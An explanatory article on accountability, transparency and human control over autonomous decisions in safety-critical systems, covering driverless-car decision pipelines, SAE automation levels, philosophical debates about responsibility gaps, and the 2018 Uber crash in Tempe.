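# Accountability, transparency and control when machines decide in safety-critical systems

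## Decisions without a human, and the three problems they raise

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as car brakes, flight controls or an insulin pump. People used to make nearly all the decisions in such systems while machines carried them out, but some machines now do both. An autonomous decision is a choice with physical or clinical effect that a system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. The most familiar examples are on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 such rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

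When machines decide without a human, three problems arise. The first is accountability, or who answers for the harm a decision does. The second is transparency, or how outsiders can learn what happened and why. The third is control, or how to keep a system within safe limits when it must act in seconds on uncertain information.

### One decision at a crossing

Engineers usually divide the work of an automated vehicle into stages. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a joint work from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, calls them sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Suppose a driverless car nears a junction without traffic lights while another car approaches from a different direction.

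The car first has to sense the other vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shape and distance with laser light, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Every measurement contains some noise, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. The car's estimate of its own position is also inexact.

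Software then sorts the measurements into objects, and its output is a probability. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that rates part of a video frame as 83 percent likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it rates the same object as 26 percent likely to be a pedestrian and 67 percent likely to be a road sign.

No sensor can measure what the other driver intends to do, so the software has to predict it. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Cornell University that has one model of motion for each possible manoeuvre (straight on, left, right). It runs the models in parallel and raises the probability of whichever best fits the latest measurements. At one moment described in the paper, the system gives "straight on" a probability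 of 79 percent. It then predicts the other car's path, with a margin of error around each future position.

Planning turns these quantities into a choice. Xu and colleagues calculate the probability of a collision as

P = 1 − Φ(d / σ)

where d is the predicted gap between the two vehicles at their closest approach, σ is the combined uncertainty about both positions along the line between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measure the gap between circles drawn around the vehicles, which makes the estimate err on the high side. Their limit is 1 percent, and to meet it the gap must be at least 2.3 times σ. In the example P comes out at 42 percent, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.2 σ. So the car yields: the software marks the area that the other vehicle will sweep through and sets a goal short of it.

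The last step is action. A filter adjusts the planned acceleration just enough to keep the car inside the safe area. The brakes and steering then carry out the adjusted plan, with some further error if the road is wet. One full cycle takes 12.7 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 18 centimetres.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of uncertainty matters. The full system had no collisions in 100 simulated crossings. Collisions rose to 29 percent when they replaced the estimate of the other driver's intention with a random guess, to 9 percent when the forecast assumed constant speed in a straight line, and to 5 percent when the system treated measured positions as nearly perfect. These rates come from a simple simulated crossing with two vehicles, so they are not estimates for city traffic, but they show that a fault at one stage can cause crashes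 while the other stages work as designed. Caution also slowed the full system, which took 1.9 times as long to cross as a car with an empty road. A simpler planner that treated its forecasts as certain took 1.2 times as long but collided in 36 percent of trials.

This system acts on the single most likely manoeuvre, so a less likely but more dangerous one affects its decision only indirectly, by widening the margin of error around the other car. That design choice is open to question, but Xu and colleagues defend it, arguing that a weighted average over all manoeuvres can understate the risk.

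*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that many vehicles do not carry uncertainty from one stage to the next. Doing so helps only if the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events rated at 90 percent happen about nine times in ten. In one of the paper's simulated comparisons, a planner working from badly calibrated forecasts swerved hard to avoid places where the other cars were unlikely to be. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes weighing each uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. For example, finding out whether an object on the far pavement is a bin or a postbox usually would not change it.

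### Where the human stands

A person can relate to such a decision in three ways. In the first, a human approves each decision before it takes effect. One example is AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Burton and colleagues examine. It uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends dose levels for intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor decides whether to follow the recommendation. This approval is a safeguard only if the doctor thinks about the recommendation, and Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may stop questioning the advice.

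In the second arrangement, the system acts by itself while a human supervises and may intervene. For example, a driver supervises a car that steers and brakes itself on the motorway. The wearer of an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes is also a supervisor, but only while awake and watching it.

In the third arrangement, no human can intervene in time. Examples are the driverless taxi at the crossing and an implanted defibrillator, which detects a deadly heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. Policy documents often call the first two arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) summarises ethics guidelines in which an expert group appointed by the European Commission used both terms, together with "in command". A human in command decides whether and when to use the system, which is possible even where nobody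 could intervene in individual decisions.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides a finer scale for cars. It is a voluntary standard from an engineering association and is widely cited in laws and by manufacturers.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
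| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Level 2 is driver assistance, and the driver must supervise throughout. In the standard, a system at level 3 or above is an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task while it is switched on. At level 3 the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over. A level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition without that help. This condition is a stable stopped state, for example on the hard shoulder.

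The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another might be a single military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour. A buyer learns little from a level number without knowing the domain. It can also be hard to tell from inside a moving car where the domain ends. SAE International gives the example of a level 3 system that needs visible lane markings. The system can cross a short faded stretch by following the car ahead, but has to call for the human when the markings vanish for longer.

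No driving level matches the first arrangement, because traffic moves too fast for a person to approve each manoeuvre. Remote assistance comes closest, although the vehicle still does all the driving. In another of the standard's examples, a level 4 vehicle stops before an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

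These levels describe roles that the manufacturer assigns by design. A driver who neglects the road while a level 1 system is on still has the role of driver. SAE International adds that its roles are technical, and that words like "driver" and "operate" may have different legal meanings. A level therefore does not determine who is accountable for a crash.

### Three ways of answering for harm

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain what happened and to face consequences for it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Burton and colleagues trace its two usual conditions back to Aristotle. The person must have had relevant control over the action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences. Ignorance caused by negligence does not excuse them. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and it can exist without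 moral blame.

Moral blame, liability and accountability can fall on different parties, as an invented case shows. A delivery firm runs driverless vans and pays an outside workshop to align their sensors. One evening a mechanic skips the alignment and signs the form anyway. The next morning a van misjudges its distance to a cyclist and breaks her leg. Moral blame falls mainly on the mechanic, who knew what the alignment was for and could easily have done it. The firm is liable because local law makes it pay for any injury its vans cause, whoever was careless. The safety director named in the operating permit must explain every injury to the regulator and can be removed from the job, so she is accountable, even though she has never met the mechanic.

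Now suppose the mechanic did the work properly, and the van went wrong because the cyclist was carrying a large mirror, a situation nobody had thought to test. The firm still pays and the director still explains, but it is much less clear that anyone deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting but no one meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility.

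Replacing a human driver with software can also leave a gap in liability. Under English common law, as Burton and colleagues described it in 2019, an employer normally pays for the harm an employee causes by driving carelessly on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which a machine cannot do because it is not a legal person. If software replaces the driver, the victim must therefore prove that the firm or the manufacturer was careless, or that the product was defective, unless a statute provides another route.

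### Facts about a system, reasons for a decision

Transparency means that outsiders can get facts about a system's design, records and failures. An explanation is an account of why the system made a particular decision. The European guidelines include both under transparency, but a company can have either without the other. It might publish its crash counts and a diagram of its software and still be unable to say why a car braked on a particular occasion. Or its engineers might work out exactly why the car braked but not disclose what they found.

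The decision at the crossing came with a usable explanation. The system rated "straight on" at 79 percent, put the collision risk at 42 percent against a limit of 1 percent, and yielded. An investigator who has the log can check each figure and dispute it. This is possible because the system's separate stages pass numbers to one another. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes an end-to-end approach, in which engineers train perception, prediction and planning jointly as one network that maps sensor data directly to a path. In such a network, these figures need not exist.

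Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems of this kind, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A Waymo executive told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar, but Waymo competes with these firms and has an interest in the comparison. The systems also differ less than the companies' statements suggest, as the title of Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* indicates. Waymo trains its own model end to end, but the model also outputs readable intermediate results such as objects and road layout, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

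### Acting before certainty

A self-driving car that waits until it is sure what another driver intends will react too late. Waiting has consequences, and so does stopping on a fast road. More reasoning does not always help, because it takes time. Waymo uses a large vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but has found such models too slow for real-time control. "Milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI.

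A stricter safety rule can make a system less safe. Xu and colleagues compared their system with a planner that had to satisfy the 1 percent limit at every future step it calculated. As uncertainty grew, the clearance the planner required became wider than the lane. In 14.2 percent of cycles it found no solution and repeated its last workable command. It collided in 10 of 100 trials.

Designers also cannot list every situation in advance. Burton and colleagues call the result a semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Everyone wants a car to obey the traffic rules, but most people also want it to cross a solid line carefully when an obstacle blocks the lane, and nobody can write down all such exceptions. After more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo still says it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road".

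How a system behaves in situations outside the list therefore matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues tested this with small robots, one of which drove in a zigzag that matched none of the three manoeuvres. The estimated intentions jumped back and forth, the calculated risk stayed high, and the other robot waited until the way was clear. That was the right behaviour, but the test covered a single scenario on a floor three metres square. Designers can also reduce the problem by narrowing the operational design domain, confining learned components to limited tasks or keeping a human supervisor. Burton and colleagues note that each measure removes some of the benefit the system was meant to provide.

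Learned components make all of this harder. In ordinary software a programmer writes a rule, and a reviewer can trace it back to a requirement and test its boundaries. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian, so engineers train a network on examples. This postpones the specification problem until someone has to demonstrate that the trained network does what people intended. When the classifier took a pedestrian for a road sign, no part had failed and no line of code was wrong. The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctions, and Burton and colleagues argue that it is necessary but insufficient here.

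Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a compromise between rule-based methods, which are often easier to inspect and verify, and learned ones, which usually scale better. They cite DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency triage, whose designers chose rules written by clinicians so that staff could examine its reasoning. AI Clinician learned its policy from data. Testing it directly would mean following its advice and seeing how patients fare, which could harm them. Its developers instead estimated from past records how its choices would have turned out, which required them to model doctors as if they looked only at the patient's present state and ignored the history.

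The three problems depend on one another. Without records and an explanation, nobody can tell the skipped alignment from the unforeseen mirror or assign blame with any confidence. Blaming someone who lacked control may be unfair, since control is a condition of moral responsibility, and a person named in the rules as supervisor may have had no real chance to act. The 1 percent limit at the crossing involves control, transparency and accountability, because a person chose it before the car moved, an investigator can find it in the log, and someone can be asked to defend it.

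## The argument that nobody is responsible

In the case of the cyclist and the mirror, a van injures someone and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make such cases common. Much of his argument is about how much programmers can control.

### The argument step by step

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual that describes what a device will do passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In another example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks no one is to blame here and society bears the cost.

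He then lets the vehicle drive itself. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these memories to pick a route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the fatal choice depended on data the vehicle collected after it landed. Cases like this support a general argument:

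1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. For some of the things a learning machine does, neither its makers nor its users have that knowledge and control.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues only for the claim about humans. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also argues for the claim about machines, using the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that neither the people involved nor the aircraft can be held responsible, because the programmers could not predict the aircraft's choice, the commanding officer did not control it, and the aircraft cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Since he holds that a just war requires someone to answer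 for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Matthias thinks moral practice and the law will have to change, because society will not give up learning machines. He does not call for a ban on them.

### Control

A neural network stores what it has learned as a table of numerical weights, and nobody can predict its future behaviour by reading them. Some machines also keep learning in use by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

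Matthias considers having an expert check each decision made by a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. He rejects this obvious remedy because the system is meant to serve places that have no senior pathologist.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after sale. If the software doesn't change after release, engineers can test the exact version that people will use and withdraw it if it fails. Even a network that has stopped learning can surprise them, though, as happened when the classifier mistook a pedestrian for a road sign. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) separates control over what a system can do from control over how it does it. Engineers who give a car the ability to overtake decide what it can do, but they may not understand how it will use that ability. If cars also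 learn on the road, two of the same model can come to behave differently, so a regulator who has tested one can no longer assume that the others will behave like it.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Matthias sets a high standard for how much a person must foresee. He writes in a footnote that it is no use knowing that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, because a statistic does not rule out errors by a given machine.

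It seems too strict to blame people only for the particular harms they foresaw. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, or where, and is still to blame when he hits someone. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) gives the more usual condition, that the person knew or should have known the harm could result. Someone who foresees a kind of failure can meet this condition without foreseeing the specific case.

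Goetze contrasts two philosophers' views of when someone "should have known". For Michael Zimmerman, ignorance is blameworthy only if it stems from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. George Sher requires only that the ignorance come from the person's own character and habits of mind. Suppose an engineer never thought about cyclists carrying mirrors because cyclists do not interest her. Sher could blame her, while Zimmerman would first ask whether she had knowingly skipped part of her job.

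Foreseeing a kind of failure is not enough for blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a traveller who knows that muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. But the traveller is the victim, and there is a mugger to blame. Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver, which Goetze discusses, is a closer comparison. The driver is sober, alert and within the rules, but kills a child who runs into the road. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills, but we do not blame this one, because he took proper care and people accept the remaining risk on the roads. The same test should apply to a machine's makers, who are to blame for a foreseeable kind of failure if the risk was unreasonable or they neglected precautions.

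### Releasing the machine as the wrongful act

If so, the fault may lie in the decision to put the machine into use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a car company's manager is to blame for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They also blame the head of a road safety agency who allows it. They are more hesitant to blame developers, who have less say over a release.

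Matthias concedes that a manufacturer who sells adaptive lifts without a proper warning may be responsible for selling them, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a lift does, and adds that there may be no safer system to sell. Sparrow considers a comparison between autonomous weapons and long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for them. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be answering for someone else's choice. The comparison fits today's automated cars better. A car has no aims of its own, so when it miscalculates its distance to a cyclist, the error is much more like a stray shell.

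Blaming people for releasing a machine therefore covers many of the cases that worried Matthias. The blame is not always proportional to the harm, because two managers who release equally untested cars make equally bad decisions, even if only one car kills someone. This blame also leaves out some harm. A company might test its cars thoroughly, publish their limits and run them only where they do better than human drivers. One of the cars will still injure somebody eventually, and perhaps no one did anything wrong.

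### Machines and companies

Sparrow considers whether a robot could itself take the blame. He argues that docking its wages, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Such a robot would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as serious as losing a soldier. For the foreseeable future, he expects military robots to be like child soldiers, too autonomous for their commanders to control fully but unable to answer for themselves. Thomas Hellström suggests that machines retrained with rewards and penalties respond to something like praise and blame, but Goetze replies that this is closer to retraining a dangerous dog.

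A company is a more promising candidate for responsibility. Suppose that one team at a robotaxi firm knows that a camera fails in low sun, and another knows that a new route runs due west at sunset. No employee knows enough to foresee the crash, but the firm would have foreseen it if it had made the teams share what they knew. The firm has procedures for gathering information, making decisions and correcting them, and these closely resemble knowledge and control.

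There are two main objections to holding a company responsible. The first is that a company cannot feel guilt and its fines fall on other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote an old complaint that such bodies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Anyone who says robots cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer has to explain why companies can be. Perhaps companies differ because they consist of people who can understand a criticism and act on it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke raise the second objection, that collective blame can land on members who were neither malicious nor careless, and that when everyone is responsible, no one may end up answering for the harm. This is a reason not to divide the blame among employees, but a weaker reason not to blame the firm itself for failing to connect what its teams knew. Matthias now puts large companies at the centre of the problem.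 He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

### Several gaps

So far "the gap" has meant that nobody can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four things that can be missing when a machine takes part in a decision.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who meets the conditions for blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
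| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to justify decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits in some US states |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A technology manager sincerely believes that her products' effects on people's well-being are not her concern |

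"Moral accountability" is a narrower idea here than accountability in general, since it asks people to explain themselves but not to face consequences.

Closing one of these gaps may not close another. Software that makes a diagnosis intelligible would help a doctor discuss it with her patient. But an engineer who can explain a crash afterwards may still have been unable to foresee it, so the explanation does not make her blameworthy. A manager who releases an unpredictable car is to blame even if no one finds out why it crashed. The gaps also worsen one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that when more people have a legitimate excuse, fewer have an incentive to prevent the harm. Gaps can also arise without learning machines. When many agencies exchange data and each introduces a small error, a citizen may be unable to find out whom to complain to.

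Burton and colleagues divide the problem differently, into a semantic gap, a responsibility gap and a liability gap. They trace all three to a complex environment, a complex system and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. AI Clinician, which advises on sepsis treatment, illustrates each gap. It has a semantic gap because its developers want it to cure patients, but it has only the numbers in the electronic record. Some fluid losses never enter that record, so the system may recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

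Suppose a doctor follows a computer system's advice and the patient dies. The developers could not have specified everything they intended, and the doctor could not fully see how the system reached its recommendation. This is the responsibility gap, although it is narrower than with a driverless car because the doctor made the final decision. The liability gap concerns the family's claim for compensation. Under English law as it stood in 2019, a doctor who reasonably relied on the system was not negligent, even if a colleague who gave the same advice would have been. A claim against the manufacturer was difficult too. Under the statute on defective products, a manufacturer was not liable if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Legislators can close the liability gap by naming someone who must pay.

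### Meaningful human control

One reply to Matthias is that he asks for the wrong kind of control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine when it reliably reacts to what the person does. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, control depends on whether the machine, together with the people and organisations around it, fits human reasons and abilities. The definition has two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply to the four gaps.

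The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A driverless car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read might meet this condition unsupervised. The first step in applying the condition is to map everyone whose plans shape the system, including drivers, managers and regulators.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role. A car fails this condition if its managers understand the risks but lack the motivation to prevent accidents, and the drivers, who have the motivation, lack the skill. Blaming the driver would then make her a scapegoat,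 or "moral crumple zone".

This answers Matthias, because a person can meet the tracing condition without predicting everything the machine does. In the mirror case, it would be enough if someone at the delivery firm knew that the sensors misjudge unusual shapes, accepted responsibility for that weakness and had the power to keep the vans off busy cycle routes. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that many systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control, including some that reprogram themselves. For those machines they come close to agreeing with Matthias, and the remedy would be not to use them. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons should take priority when a company wants to test quickly and pedestrians want to be safe.

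To handle conflicts of that kind, Burton and colleagues borrow a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting judge borderline situations, such as a car breaking the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They compare these judgements with their general principles and with what is technically feasible, and revise the judgements or the principles until they fit together. The car's behaviour in those situations then reflects a decision that identifiable people made. The method does not help with situations nobody thought of, or with changes after the design is finished.

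### Taking responsibility without blame

Goetze accepts that often no one is to blame. He is dissatisfied with purely legal remedies, such as making owners pay for damage by their machines as they do for damage by straying cattle, because these assign costs without settling who is morally responsible. His own answer starts with a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood what being a parent involves.

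Goetze explains this by what he calls moral entanglement, which arises when someone cannot say exactly where their own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents shaped the child, who then acted alone. Similarly, developers choose the training data, define what the system is rewarded for and judge when training is complete, and the system then acts without them. When it does harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would owe: apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can and change the system. In return, they may take some credit when it does good.

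The proposal gives victims something that a verdict of "no one's fault" does not, but it leaves the culpability gap open and will not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. Another difficulty is that Goetze ties the strength of the duty to how important the connection is to a person's identity, so that a parent owes more than a citizen whose country has done wrong. An engineer who regards her work as just a job would then seem to owe the injured cyclist less than a devoted colleague does, which is hard to accept.

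Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke assign responsibility, in the sense of blame, to users. They argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely among people, because it cannot respect the rights of others. Its only such right comes from a user who employs it for some purpose, and that user takes on the duties that come with it. The argument works well for a firm that runs delivery vans but is less convincing for someone who merely owns a driverless car and cannot inspect or alter its software.

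### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers think the problem is old, or smaller than it looks. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

There is good evidence that the problem is old. Porter and colleagues note that anyone who delegates a task, even to another person, runs some risk that it will go against their wishes. Political theorists have long written about the "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where many small contributions add up to a bad result. Sebastian Köhler, as Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report, compares autonomous machines to trained dogs, which people can use responsibly or irresponsibly. The hard cases that remain, in his view, are accidents. But Porter and colleagues think autonomy widens the responsibility gap substantially,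 and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that opaque software adds a difficulty that bureaucracies did not have.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that some responsibility gaps are tolerable, a position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci examine at length. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this without finding a culprit. Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous machines the same way under strict conditions. The technology must reduce the total risk and also keep the risk to each person as small as possible, so that lowering the average risk does not leave a few people in greater danger. The tolerated rate of failure must be as low as technologically feasible. If a machine meets these conditions and still kills someone, they see a culpability gap but no injustice.

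Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to arguments from tolerable risk because an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible when he does wrong. That is true, but it assumes that someone did wrong, which is in doubt when a company has tested a machine carefully and released it within sensible limits. In those cases Simpson and Müller seem to be right, and the victim has a claim to help and to an honest account of what happened.

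A more serious objection is that engineers, because they know what is feasible, might in practice also decide what counts as safe enough. They might then sincerely conclude after an accident that nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to medical negligence, where courts once relied on professional opinion to decide whether a doctor had taken reasonable care. Judges have moved away from this because a profession's view of reasonable care can be too conservative or serve its own members.

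## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the plea of the safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found failures by the safety driver, Uber and the state, but only the safety driver received a criminal sentence.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber was developing the system to drive mapped routes by itself (SAE level 4). During testing, an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)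 reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

Herzberg was crossing from the central median under street lights, at a place with no crosswalk. The speed limit was 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
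| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path. It normally combined an object's recorded positions with a goal typical of its class, so it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, which in Herzberg's case would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would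 cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Unstable labels are common in machine vision, as with the classifier that mistook a pedestrian for a road sign. They are much less dangerous if the system keeps a record of where the object has been. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

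The system planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to give itself time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. This concern had some basis, since another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

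After that second, Herzberg was still in the car's path. Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if doing so would prevent a collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay might not have saved her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, within Uber's limit on how fast braking force could build up, it would still have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph. The more serious failure came in the four seconds before that, when the system had detected her but did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

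The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the brake's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. The British organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. The conflict between the two systems was solvable, since Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on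 which system's braking command should take priority.

### What the driver could have done

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was 44 and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed that she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

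The safety driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the automated system, but its records showed no interaction at the time. She also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

The NTSB tested that account at the site. The car was leaving a long curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and even a careful driver might not have noticed her yet. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight and she was in plain view, 74 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start braking. That is enough time for most drivers. A human could also brake harder than Uber's software was programmed to.

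### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation accidents. People are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, so improving the machine can make its supervisor less reliable. In Tempe, Uber's cars had completed the route about 50,000 times. Earlier that evening, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident, and each such lapse makes watching seem less necessary.

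Responding to an alarm is easier than watching for a failure without one. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. In the moments before the crash, she had to notice without any prompt that the system had misjudged what it detected. A machine that does not recognise a hazard usually cannot warn anyone about it, so the supervisor gets no alarm in the cases where she is needed most.

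Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites aviation research that found pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and their skills fade with disuse. She also reports that Google's self-driving project abandoned cars that drive themselves but hand control to a human in the hardest moments, because the team saw no reasonable way to make the handover work.

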